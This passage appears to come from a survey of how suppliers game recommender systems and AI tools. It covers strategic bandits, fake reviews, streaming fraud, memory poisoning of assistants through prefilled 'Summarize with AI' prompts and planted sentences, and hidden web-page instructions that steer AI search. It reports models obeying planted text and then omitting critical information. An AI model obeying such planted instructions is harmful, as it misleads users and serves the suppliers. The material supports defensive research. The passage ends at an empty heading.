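The reasoning is easiest to follow with $c = 2$, $\delta = 0.9$, a long future and almost no random picks. Each unit of quality today raises the creator's chance of a recommendation in any later round by at most $\eta$. All these future chances together are worth at most

$$\eta\,(0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + \dots) = 9\eta.$$

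A creator therefore gains at most $9\eta p$ from content of quality $p$, which costs $p^2$ to produce. If $p$ is more than $9\eta$, the creator would do better to make no effort. With $\eta = 1/\sqrt{t}$, the limit on quality is about 0.9 at step 100 and 0.09 at step 10,000.

Patience delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. If $\delta$ is 0.99, the limit is still about 0.99 at step 10,000, but it keeps falling at the same rate. Hu and colleagues also find a decline when the learner sees only the results of its own recommendations.

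The learner may have low regret throughout, because regret only compares its choices with others it could have made from the content that creators actually produced. If every creator has stopped trying, no other choice would have been much better.

Hu and colleagues find that a faster learning rate, a seemingly obvious solution, can cause new problems, including that the creators' game may have no simple equilibrium. They also point out a conflict with earlier work on patient suppliers, which delayed the learner's use of feedback to discourage gaming. The delay postpones the rewards of honest effort as well as those of gaming.

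### Dropping creators who stop trying

Hu and colleagues instead add a minimum standard. Their first algorithm, PunishHedge, permanently stops recommending any creator whose content falls below a quality $q$. The standard has to be low enough that creators prefer meeting it to being dropped. With $P$ creators, this requires

$$q < \left(\frac{\delta}{P}\right)^{1/c}.$$

With ten creators, $c=2$ and $\delta=0.9$, the limit is 0.3. Content of this quality costs 0.09 per round, and an equal share of the audience brings in 0.1, leaving a profit of 0.01. A creator who makes no effort saves 0.09 now but loses future profits worth $9 \times 0.01 = 0.09$. If the standard is slightly below 0.3, the creator earns more by continuing to make the effort. Under ordinary Hedge, quality would have to fall below 0.3 after about 900 steps.

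If the standard is too high, creators will stop trying and accept being dropped. They would do so at a standard of 0.4, for example, because meeting it would cost them 0.16 per round and earn them 0.1. The learner therefore needs rough estimates of what content costs to produce and how patient creators are. If new tools halved the cost of production, the learner could raise the standard from just under 0.3 to about 0.42, but without an updated cost estimate, users would still get content of quality 0.3.

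Having more creators makes the problem worse because each expects a smaller share of the audience. With 1,000 creators instead of ten, the highest workable standard falls from 0.3 to 0.03.

A minimum quality standard can also make some users worse off. On the advertising-funded platform that Chen and colleagues analyse, the standard motivates creators partly because the platform shows some viewers items that aren't worth their attention.

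A single standard also makes every creator produce the same kind of content, which is a disadvantage when users' tastes differ. The second algorithm, PunishUserUtility, gives each creator a separate standard. It sends each user to the creator whose standard suits them best, and drops any creator whose content falls short of their own standard for any user.

Suppose half the users like only drama and half like only comedy, with ten creators, $c = 4$ and $\delta = 0.9$. If every creator has to make the same blend of the two, users get about 0.39 each. With separate standards, the learner can send all the drama fans to one creator and all the comedy fans to another. Each of these creators has half the audience and can afford a quality of

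$$(0.9 \times 0.5)^{1/4} \approx 0.82,$$

all of which benefits their users. The other eight creators get no audience. The improvement comes partly from specialisation and partly from protecting two creators from competition, which a platform might find hard to justify to the rest.

Both algorithms also require data on the quality of everything creators publish, including content the learner did not recommend. Hu and colleagues' 2026 version still leaves open how to punish creators when the learner has this data only for content it recommends, or has to infer quality from noisy signals such as clicks. A creator could meet a standard based on clicks by publishing clickbait.

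### Sellers that misreport their products

Online shops often rely on product data from sellers. *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2024) studies sellers who can misreport a product's features but can't change how much it benefits users. That benefit is a weighted sum of the true features, such as a kettle's capacity and how quickly it boils.

Even a learner with the correct weights suffers linear regret if it treats sellers' reports as true. Every seller reports whatever makes its product look best for the current user, so all the products look equally good and the learner has to guess which is best.

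The proposed defence borrows the "grim trigger" from the theory of repeated games, in which a player cooperates until the other side cheats and then never cooperates again. The learner adds up the benefits that a seller's reports promised in the rounds when it was chosen. After $n$ showings, it permanently drops the seller if

$$\text{total promised} > \text{total delivered} + 2\sqrt{n\log T}.$$

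The last term allows for bad luck. Over 10,000 rounds, a seller that overpromises by 0.2 each time is caught after about 920 showings, while one that overpromises by less than 0.06 will probably never be caught.

The learner usually has to estimate the weights as well, and sellers can distort these estimates. The paper's second algorithm, OptGTM, handles this by estimating separate weights for each seller. If a seller doubles all its figures, the learner's estimated weights for that seller halve, and its predictions are still right. The learner never learns the true features, but it doesn't need them to choose well. Separate weights also prevent a group of sellers from distorting a shared estimate so that the learner drops an honest competitor.

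OptGTM evaluates each seller using the predictions it made at the time. Weights fitted to the results afterwards could hide a seller's misreporting.

Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated five sellers over 20 epochs of 10,000 rounds. At first, when all the sellers were honest, the standard algorithm LinUCB did better than OptGTM because it could pool data from all of them. As the sellers learned to misreport their features, LinUCB became almost as bad as choosing at random. OptGTM performed about equally well throughout. Sellers still misreported under OptGTM, but this had little effect on what users got.

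### Lies that pass the test

These guarantees assume that sellers never make themselves look worse than they are. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that occasional understatement can defeat the test. Suppose a hotel is worth 1 to half of all guests and nothing to the rest, and knows which guests are which. A rival hotel is worth 0.4 to everyone. If the first hotel reports 0.5 for every guest, it wins every time and delivers 0.5 on average, as reported. The learner sees a mixture of good and bad stays that could easily be luck. Honest reports would have given guests 0.7 on average.

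*COBRA* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2025) checks each seller by using the other sellers' data to predict what it should deliver, and drops the seller if its results fall clearly short. A seller can't influence the prediction it is judged against, and the method requires no payments. If the other sellers are honest, honesty is approximately a best response.

This works best for products that resemble others on the market. If a shop sells one copper kettle and the rest are steel, the other sellers' results may reveal little about what copper is worth. Verma and colleagues show that their guarantee can become useless without this similarity, and they call this a limitation of the method.

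Sellers can also work together to keep a better competitor from being tried. *MESHA* (Li and Zhong, 2026) examines a learner that has a fixed number of trials to find the best option, such as a company interviewing job candidates. Efficient methods concentrate on the options whose features seem most informative. Weak candidates can coordinate their reports so that the best candidate looks like a blend of them. The learner then concludes that interviewing the weak candidates will tell it everything about the best one, so it never interviews the best one. The weak candidates can do this and still pass a grim-trigger test.

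Li and Zhong's algorithm ignores the reports when deciding whom to test. With 16 candidates and 6,400 trials, it gives each candidate 100 trials, keeps the best half, gives those 200 each, and repeats this until one is left. It also drops candidates whose reports don't fit their results. Its chance of failure falls exponentially as the number of trials increases. But in a shop, the trials are real purchases, so equal testing means that many customers get poor products.

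### Copies of the same item

A seller that can't make its product look better may be able to list more copies of it. If a learner needs 50 showings to reject a poor item, a seller with 1,000 copies could take up 50,000 showings before the learner rejects them all.

In *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication*, Shin, Lee and Ok (2021) prove that UCB1, a standard version of UCB, always rewards additional copies, so every seller wants to list as many as possible. Their alternative, H-UCB, first chooses a seller based on the combined record of all its items and then chooses one of those items. A seller's copies therefore share a single trial period, and they can even hurt the seller, because the learner has more listings to search through before it finds the best one.

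In simulations with five sellers, the worst seller's revenue under UCB1 rose almost in proportion to the number of copies it listed, but the number of copies had no effect under H-UCB.

H-UCB relies on sellers realising that copies don't help. In another simulation, all five sellers listed copies anyway, and the best seller's 210 listings included only ten of its best item. H-UCB's regret grew almost linearly. A more robust version, RH-UCB, samples a limited number of listings from each seller and gives every seller a longer trial. RH-UCB found the best item, but performs worse than H-UCB when the best seller doesn't make copies.

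Sellers may also list several items because they don't know which is best. *Replication-proof Bandit Mechanism Design with Bayesian Agents* (Shin, Esmaeili and Hajiaghayi, 2023) studies sellers that know only the distribution their items' quality is drawn from. This makes preventing copies much harder to analyse, even with one seller, but the paper gives an algorithm that prevents them with regret of the same order as in the earlier work.

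### Honest feedback and lasting identities

The guarantees for UCB-S and OptGTM already cover sellers who know the algorithm and respond as well as they can, so better tools for writing descriptions don't weaken these defences the way they weaken a filter for bait phrases. But all the methods described here depend on two conditions that better tools could undermine.

One requirement for these tests is honest feedback about what users got. A seller that can forge this feedback can pass the tests, and one that can forge complaints may be able to get a competitor permanently dropped. The feedback also has to come late enough, since a rating given on the day a kettle arrives won't show that it breaks after a year.

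The other condition is that a seller can't return under a new name. Shin, Lee and Ok consider accounts much harder to copy than items, because registration requires real identification such as a social security number or a bank account. If a seller can open many accounts anyway, H-UCB gives each account its own trial period, and copying becomes profitable again.

Sellers can also weaken the threat of elimination by returning under new names, because UCB scores newcomers optimistically. Suppose a seller with a reward of 0.5 competes with one that has 0.8, and the weaker seller writes a description that everyone clicks on. With the margins that UCB-S uses over 50,000 rounds, the learner would show the weaker seller roughly 200 times before switching to the better one, which is too few times to detect the exaggeration. Each new name would get the seller about 200 more showings. With a hundred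 names, it would get about 20,000, or 40 per cent of the total.

The learner could give newcomers fewer trials, but it would miss some good new products. It could also charge a registration fee higher than the profit from 200 clicks. This would make returning unprofitable for the bad seller, but honest newcomers would have to pay it too, before making any sales.

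## Fake ratings, bought streams and planted memories

The tests in the previous section rely on honest reports of what users got. Some suppliers forge this kind of evidence. They leave the item unchanged and invent ratings from people who don't exist, streams nobody listened to, or preferences the user never expressed.

### Fake neighbours

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a user will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested what happens when some of those people are fake. In one method they studied, the predicted rating of item $i$ for user $u$ is

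$$p_{u,i} = \bar{r}_u + \frac{\sum_v w_{uv}\,(r_{v,i} - \bar{r}_v)}{\sum_v |w_{uv}|},$$

where $\bar{r}_u$ is the user's average rating and $w_{uv}$ is the similarity between the user and neighbour $v$. Each neighbour's rating of the item counts relative to that neighbour's own average, and similar neighbours count for more.

Suppose the user and all her neighbours give 3.5 stars on average. Two genuine neighbours, each with a similarity of 0.6, gave a new film 2 and 3 stars. Her predicted rating is

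$$3.5 + \frac{0.6 \times (-1.5) + 0.6 \times (-0.5)}{1.2} = 2.5.$$

The film's supplier then creates three profiles that each have a similarity of 0.4 to her and give the film 5 stars. The prediction becomes

$$3.5 + \frac{-1.2 + 3 \times 0.4 \times 1.5}{1.2 + 1.2} = 3.75.$$

The recommender now predicts that she will like the film more than most, even though the fake profiles resemble her less than the real neighbours do.

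A fake profile promoting a film can pass for a user with similar tastes by rating other films close to their average, which many sites publish. Lam and Riedl added 100 such profiles to data from 7,463 users of the film site MovieLens. The 22 promoted films then appeared in users' top 40 recommendations about nineteen times as often. The system's average prediction error rose by only about 0.02 stars, so an operator monitoring overall accuracy could easily have missed the attack.

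Films with few ratings were the easiest to promote, because the fake profiles had fewer genuine neighbours to displace. Lam and Riedl suggested giving new films some initial ratings from trusted sources. They also recommended comparing films with each other instead of comparing users. With that method, the same 100 profiles roughly doubled how often the films appeared, from a lower starting point.

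The fake profiles in this experiment rated every film on the site, which would be easy to spot, but a careful supplier could rate fewer. *AlignPoison* (2026) attacks newer systems called generative recommenders, which predict a shopper's next item from the sequence of earlier ones. In one example, poisoned training data changed where a metal clamp ranked for a shopper whose latest item was a digital caliper.

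### Five-star reviews in exchange for a refund

Some Amazon sellers pay real customers to write fake reviews. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, identified these sellers by sending research assistants into the private Facebook groups where the sellers recruited reviewers. Anyone could find the groups by searching Facebook for "Amazon Review". On an average day in 2020, the researchers counted about 23 groups, each with around 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews.

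A typical seller asked a group member to buy the product, wait ten days and post a detailed five-star review. The seller then refunded the price through PayPal. About 15 per cent of products also came with a commission, which averaged $6.24. Because the reviewer had bought the product, Amazon labelled the review a verified purchase.

The study by He and colleagues followed about 1,500 products. After recruitment began, their average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled, and sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. The ratings fell back within two to four weeks.

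Many sellers also cut prices or advertised more during this time, so fake reviews may not explain the whole increase in sales. To isolate the effect of fake reviews, He and colleagues used Amazon's unusually large purge of reviews in March 2020. Sellers who had recruited reviewers just before or during the purge got little benefit from them. The other sellers' sales rank improved by about 16 per cent relative to this group.

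The study found little support for some economists' argument that fake reviews could be harmless, like advertising, if good sellers used them to get new products noticed. In the eight weeks after sellers stopped recruiting, average ratings fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars and the share of one-star reviews increased, particularly for young products. Ratings were bound to fall somewhat once the paid reviews stopped, but they fell below the pre-recruitment average of 4.3 stars.

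Amazon eventually deleted about half of these products' reviews and seemed to choose them well. But it deleted them more than 100 days late on average, after the sellers had already benefited.

Most of a seller's cost for a fake review was the refunded product, so requiring a purchase still makes fake reviews costly, even though language models can now write them for almost nothing. But the size of this market shows that many sellers considered fake reviews, despite being unlawful, worth the price.

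### AI-generated music and fraudulent streams

On a music service, each stream earns money for the track's supplier and can also count as evidence that people like the track. AI has made it cheap to produce tracks for fake audiences. The streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October 2026, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to its press release *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). In April, Deezer had reported almost 75,000 a day in *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). These tracks account for 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025.

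In 2025, 8 per cent of all streams on Deezer were fraudulent, according to the company's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The share for AI tracks was 85 per cent, partly because Deezer keeps all the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations. Few listeners come across them, so fraud makes up more of the streams they get. AI tracks still probably account for a minority of the fraud. Even if they made up 3 per cent of all streams, their fraudulent streams would be about 2.6 per cent of the total, or a third of all fraudulent streams.

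Deezer excluded more than 42 million AI tracks from recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026. This prevents fake listeners from causing the recommender to suggest those tracks to real listeners. Since July 2026, its policy has also been to take down AI tracks that suppliers use for fraud or that nobody has streamed for six months.

The detector looks for usually inaudible artefacts that AI music generators leave in the sound. Deezer, which licenses the detector to other companies, says it misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made ones. At that miss rate, about 180 of the 90,000 AI tracks that arrive each day would get through. Human listeners would do much worse. In a survey that Deezer commissioned, 97 per cent of people couldn't tell AI songs from human-made ones.

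However, the detector identifies how a track was made, which doesn't reliably show whether its listeners are real. It keeps AI songs that people enjoy out of recommendations, and Deezer has to detect fake streams of human-made songs separately. The detector may also need updating for new generators, although Deezer reports progress in detecting AI music without examples from the generator that made it.

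### Writing into an assistant's memory

A supplier needs many fake users to distort a collaborative filter, but may need only one sentence in a real user's stored memories to distort an AI assistant. Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were trying to plant such sentences through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

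Microsoft's researchers examined links from 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All 31 companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Some prompts were written to store whole passages of marketing copy. Free software makes such buttons easy to add to a website.

These figures are for attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many succeeded. It says success varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported.

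Web pages can also steer an assistant's answer while it is reading them, but a planted memory lasts beyond the visit. The assistant treats the planted sentence as something the user said, and uses it along with past conversations to estimate the user's preferences. It can do this months later, in a conversation about something else, even if the company has removed the button. A misleading click is weaker evidence than a planted sentence, because later clicks can outweigh it and because the sentence states the preference outright, which leaves the assistant little to estimate.

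In *Remembered as Brief*, five models summarised a news article containing one planted sentence, which told AI assistants that the reader wanted very short answers and no warnings. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved this as the user's own preference every time, while Claude Haiku 5.5 never did.

Gemini and DeepSeek later left out something critical in 93 and 84 per cent of their answers to unrelated questions, compared with 21 and 7 per cent after the same article without the line. When asked about choices that depend on personal priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy, they also picked an option for the user without explaining the trade-off in 80 and 95 per cent of answers, up from almost none.

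A supplier would benefit if an assistant remembered it as the best choice and stopped mentioning alternatives, though the planted line in this experiment did not promote any company. The experiment also saved memories after every session, which real assistants may not do.

### Screening what the assistant stores

Microsoft advises security teams to search links to assistants for words such as "remember" and "trusted source". This can find the current buttons, but suppliers can easily change the wording.

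Suppliers may not need to give the assistant any instructions. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, planted plain false statements in an assistant's memory, for example that the user had 15 playlists instead of 20. The memory system, which Karunanidhi's company develops, screens everything it stores. Its filter accepted all 360 false statements, although in other tests it caught 83 per cent of instructions hidden in outside content. These statements made up 1.2 per cent of the memory, but reduced the share of questions the assistant answered correctly from 85 to 30 per cent. A better text filter would probably not solve this, because a false statement about a user can look exactly like a true one.

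### Recording where a memory came from

Another defence is to label each memory with its source. The system has to do this when it saves the memory. Otherwise, later checks can use only the memory's text, as the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out.

Karunanidhi's system used such labels to rank outside information lower when the assistant searched its memory. The default penalty made no measurable difference because the false statements resembled the user's questions so closely that they still ranked highly. A larger penalty raised accuracy from 32 to 70 per cent in a test where most outside information was harmless. But when the correct answers themselves came from outside, the penalty hid all of them and accuracy fell to 4 per cent.

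Other systems let the assistant retrieve outside information but restrict what it can do with it. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, tested this on a simulated office assistant that paid invoices and sent reports over 60 sessions. Outside documents contained 150 planted items for each of six models, such as a false account number for a payment. The results were:

| Defence | Planted items that caused a wrong action |
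|---|---|
| None | 2% to 93%, depending on the model |
| Model sees source labels | 0–1% for four models, 15% and 67% for the others |
| Software enforces the labels | 0% for five models, 5% for the other |

With enforcement, the software asked the user before acting on an outside memory. The remaining 5 per cent came from Llama 4 Maverick, with a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten. When the simulated user approved half of the bad requests, the rate rose to 15 per cent.

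Even when nobody was attacking, enforcement reduced the share of requests that the assistant completed correctly without involving the user. The share fell by 3 to 14 percentage points, to 86 per cent for every model. Suppliers sometimes email a genuine new account number, which the user then has to confirm.

In all 990 cases where a model had access to both a trusted and an untrusted memory and used one of them, it used the trusted one. Planted memories were therefore most effective when the user had said nothing on the subject. This is a concern for shopping assistants, because few people have told theirs which brands they trust.

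The "Summarize with AI" buttons could also get past these labels. Motwani assumes that attackers can't write in the user's own messages, but these buttons prefill a message with the supplier's text. A system that trusts everything in the message box would label the planted sentence as the user's own words. To avoid this, the assistant would have to record that the text came from a link. Motwani's planted texts also weren't designed to evade the defence, so suppliers who try to evade it might succeed more often.

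### Asking users to check

Microsoft suggests that users look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't remember creating. ChatGPT users who followed this advice could end up deleting nearly all of them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT histories that users had donated and found no request to remember anything in 96 per cent of cases. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found the same for 95 per cent of 7,051 memory updates. A planted memory would therefore not stand out just because the user never asked for it.

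Some users may never check their stored memories. Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) considered the tools for managing memories rudimentary, and some didn't know the tools existed. Showing the source next to each memory would make checking easier, since a user could quickly spot a preference that came from a company's blog.

An assistant can also limit the influence of its memory without knowing which entries are false. *Remembered as Brief* had models first list what the user needed to know, without seeing the stored description of the user's personality and preferences, and then write an answer that included those points. The test used memories of an anxious user who liked short answers, and a request to keep things simple. The share of answers with a critical omission fell from 68 to 44 per cent for Gemini and from 47 to 19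 per cent for DeepSeek. A shopping assistant could similarly compare products before checking which brands it remembers as trusted. A planted recommendation couldn't then influence the comparison, but neither could the user's real brand preferences.

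## Web pages written to steer AI search

A misleading web page can reach anyone whose question leads an AI search engine to it, whereas a company could plant a memory in someone's assistant only if that person clicked a button. The suppliers here are publishers, who compete for citations and recommendations in the engine's answers.

### From question to citation

An AI search engine rewrites the user's question as one or more search queries, retrieves pages, writes an answer from them and cites some of them. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded these steps in ChatGPT. For each answer, GPT-5.5 Instant made about 1.5 queries, found 23 main results and cited six or seven pages, while GPT-5.4 Thinking made nearly 12 queries, found 74 results and cited about eight. In 1,600 runs, GPT-5.5 Instant never searched for the user's exact words.

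A publisher can try to get its page retrieved by an AI search engine, get the retrieved page cited, or influence what the answer says. Retrieval seems to matter most for citations. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, analysed 468,037 citations in answers to commercial questions. When they repeated the questions and recorded the searches, ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had retrieved. Retrieval explained 32 per cent of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, while properties of the pages explained 2.8 per cent.

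Chen and Koudas found that a paragraph that closely matched the questions people ask helped a page earn citations. This can improve the page if the paragraph answers the question well, but a false answer can match the question just as closely. Adding a block of frequently asked questions, as publishers are often advised to do, did not help. Pages with these blocks got 18 per cent more citations than pages without them, but the difference disappeared when Chen and Koudas compared pages of the same website, because widely cited websites use these blocks more.

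The model's existing knowledge also affects the answer. No supporting page accompanied 46 per cent of ChatGPT's brand mentions. In a market of small software vendors that the models barely knew, a vendor had a stable position only if the search found evidence about it. Publishers may therefore have the most influence over answers on subjects the model knows little about.

### The origin of generative engine optimization

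Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, introduced the term generative engine optimization (GEO) for rewriting content so that AI search engines make it more visible. In their test engine, GPT-3.5 answered each question from the top five Google results. The researchers used a language model to rewrite one of the five pages in one of nine ways, such as adding statistics or repeating keywords. One of their measures of visibility was the page's share of the answer:

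$$\text{visibility of page } i = \frac{\text{words in sentences that cite page } i}{\text{words in the answer}}.$$

Adding citations, quotations and statistics to a web page worked best, raising its visibility by up to 40 per cent. The largest gain in a test on Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine, was 37 per cent.

When one page gets a larger share of an answer, the others usually get less. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey, reports that adding references raised the visibility of the fifth-ranked source by 115 per cent, while the first-ranked source lost 30 per cent. It also notes that the experiment didn't test retrieval, because the engine always received the same five pages. Even in the Perplexity test, the researchers uploaded the pages as files. The rewriting methods also did not strictly require the added statistics to be true.

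*C-SEO Bench* (2025) later found that most GEO rewriting methods were largely ineffective, and that total gains shrank as more publishers used them. Conventional search optimization, which moves a page higher in the material the model reads, worked much better.

### Text addressed to the model

Publishers can also write text meant to influence the model directly. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr tested this on Bing Copilot and Perplexity in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024). They set up 50 web pages about fictitious cameras, books and news, then asked the engines for recommendations. Some of the pages contained instructions to the model that human visitors couldn't see.

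When neither product page contained hidden instructions, Bing always recommended both of two comparable fictitious cameras. When one page did, Bing recommended its camera 2.5 times as often as the other, because it recommended the other less often. When fictitious cameras were compared with real ones from established brands, hidden instructions raised the fictitious cameras' recommendation rate from 34.0 to 59.4 per cent. The real cameras' rate was 57.9 per cent.

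The researchers told the engines to search their own website, which few real users would do. This kept the fictitious cameras out of other people's results, but also meant the pages didn't have to compete to be retrieved. In a smaller test without this restriction, instructions on the research group's GitHub page affected Bing's answer about the group in all five trials.

Instructions on one page can also promote a different page. In a test with news sites, a page could make Bing cite only the attacker's chosen outlet, although this worked at most 25 per cent of the time. In 80 per cent of the successful attacks, Bing didn't mention the page with the instructions, so a user checking the citations would not have found it.

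### The publishers' dilemma

Nestaas and colleagues then asked the engines to choose among four products and varied how many of the sellers attacked. A seller could get more recommendations by attacking, however many others already did. But when all four attacked, each product got fewer recommendations than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, accessed through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when several pages contained attacks.

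Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, models this as a game between two publishers with interchangeable products. They share a market worth 1 per period. An attack costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$. If only one attack succeeds, that publisher takes the whole market. If both succeed, the publishers split a market that has shrunk to $\beta$, because users trust the answers less. The payoffs, with the first publisher's listed first, are:

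| | Second holds back | Second attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **First holds back** | $\frac{1}{2},\; \frac{1}{2}$ | $\frac{1-p}{2},\; \frac{1+p}{2}-c$ |
| **First attacks** | $\frac{1+p}{2}-c,\; \frac{1-p}{2}$ | $\frac{1-(1-\beta)p^2}{2}-c$ for each |

With $p = 0.5$, $c = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, these become:

| | Second holds back | Second attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **First holds back** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.65 |
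| **First attacks** | 0.65, 0.25 | 0.325, 0.325 |

If the second publisher holds back, the first earns 0.65 by attacking and 0.50 by holding back. If the second attacks, the first earns 0.325 by attacking and 0.25 by holding back. Attacking is the best response in both cases, so the publishers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both attack and earn 0.325 each instead of 0.50. Users also lose, because at least one attack succeeds 75 per cent of the time.

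### When restraint can last

Publishers who compete repeatedly may hold back because they fear retaliation. Suppose each uses the grim trigger described earlier, holding back until the other attacks and then attacking forever. If a publisher values the next period's profit $\delta$ times as much as this period's, Hu shows that restraint lasts when

$$\delta \ge \frac{p-2c}{p+(1-\beta)p^2}.$$

In the example, $\delta$ must be at least 0.46. If the cost of an attack falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the threshold rises to 0.74, so cheaper attacks make restraint harder to sustain. A cost of 0.01 is realistic for some markets. Hu cites experiments with model costs starting at about $15, which is 0.01 of a market worth $1,500 per period.

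Making attacks less reliable can backfire by leaving retaliation too weak to deter them. Suppose $\delta = 0.7$ and an attack costs 0.01. If every attack succeeds, the threshold is 0.61 and both publishers hold back. If a defence reduces the success rate to 20 per cent, the threshold rises to 0.80 and both attack. Users then get a manipulated answer about a third of the time, when before they got none.

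The result is different if publishers can choose a weaker attack for the same cost. In this example, the most profitable success rate is about 36 per cent, so a defence that limits success to 40 per cent makes no difference. The limit would have to be about 7 per cent for publishers to hold back again. Raising the cost of an attack to 0.027 would also be enough, whatever success rate the publishers chose. Hu suggests penalties that apply even when an attack fails, which would raise this cost.

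Restraint in this model also depends on publishers seeing each other's attacks. Hu acknowledges that they usually see only rankings, citations and traffic, which makes it harder to know when to retaliate.

### Rewriting pages to win citations

Even publishers who never attack may keep rewriting their pages to win citations. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, represent publisher $i$'s page as a point $x_i$. The page starts at $x_i^0$, and moving away from what the publisher originally wanted to say has a cost. The publisher's payoff is

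$$u_i = r_i - \lambda_i\, d(x_i, x_i^0),$$

where $r_i$ is its share of the citations, $d$ measures distance and $\lambda_i$ determines the cost of moving. The engine's answer is an average of the pages it uses, sometimes mixed with the model's own knowledge. When one publisher rewrites a page, the answer can move too, which changes what the other publishers have to match.

If only the page closest to the answer gets a citation, some markets have no equilibrium. In simulations with five publishers, the rewriting rarely stopped under this rule. Dekel and colleagues prove that it does stop, apart from changes with negligible gains, if the engine uses every publisher's page and divides the $n$ publishers' citations by the rule

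$$r_i = \frac{1}{n} + m\left(\text{average distance of the other pages} - \text{distance of page } i\right).$$

Each distance is between a page and the answer, and $m$ controls how much a closer page gains. Under this rule, a page that gets slightly closer wins a slightly larger share instead of everything. But the guarantee doesn't hold if the engine uses only some of the pages, as AI search engines normally do.

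Stability doesn't necessarily help users. In simulations where the engine used every page, giving everything to the closest page (winner-take-all) usually produced more relevant answers and citations than this rule, although publishers paid more for rewriting. But when answers relied entirely on the publishers' pages, winner-take-all made them less relevant. The model also measures relevance, not truth, so a false page can score as well as an accurate one.

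On ordinary search engines, publishers tend to copy pages that have ranked highly, as Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) note in *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*. Showing more varied results can reduce copying, but they find that this may leave publishers with no equilibrium.

The pages that real engines cite change over time. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's citation counts for pages of the same website shared 40 per cent of their variation with counts from two weeks later, but only 14 per cent with counts from ten weeks later. They attribute this drop to the engine generating new searches for every answer, so it isn't evidence that competition between publishers causes the changes.

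### Peptide sellers on Reddit

In May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, announced a ban on new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports that the moderators accused sellers of secretly posting there to influence chatbots' answers. Some of these products are sold on a grey market, so a misleading recommendation could affect someone's health. The moderators' statement is evidence of what sellers were trying to do, but it doesn't show whether they succeeded.

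Reddit is an obvious target because AI search engines often cite it. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes Cornell research in which AI research agents cited sites with user-written content in about half of all queries. The researchers found that a single planted Reddit comment could influence answers to a group of related questions.

### An invented concept reaches eight search tools

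Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested whether ordinary posts without hidden instructions can influence AI search answers. They first found which websites ten AI search tools cited most, then wrote articles on three topics: an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion on an existing subject. In April 2026 they published one article on each topic on each of nine websites. They included distinctive details in every article to look for in the tools' answers.

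| Topic | Tools that cited an article within a week | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |

The percentages cover only the tools that cited an article, from the day each tool first did so. Over the whole week and all three topics, 17.5 per cent of answers cited one of the articles.

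The invented concept had no competing pages, while existing material could compete with the opinion and possibly the product. This may explain the difference, but the topics also differed in what users asked. In a further test with ten invented topics, including products, places and food, nine were each cited by three to eight of the tools, so the weak result for the first invented product may not be typical.

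The choice of website mattered more than the number of posts. In all five matched comparisons, an article on a frequently cited website appeared in answers before its counterpart on a less-cited one. The best of the less-cited websites appeared only after 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog received no citations within a week. Of 22 popular publishing platforms the researchers examined, 15 had low or medium barriers to both opening an account and posting.

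Companies already sell this service. Liu and colleagues paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote another invented research topic, and the vendor published 13 posts within 28 minutes. Within the next hour, the Chinese assistant Doubao cited one of them and repeated its invented details. A single purchase doesn't show how often such services succeed.

A reporter got similar results with an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, in which he put himself first. Within 24 hours, Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating it, according to the BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026). Few pages would have contradicted this ranking. Deodorant brands face more competition, but a researcher got ChatGPT to recommend an invented brand over real products, according to Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026).

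### How search companies have responded

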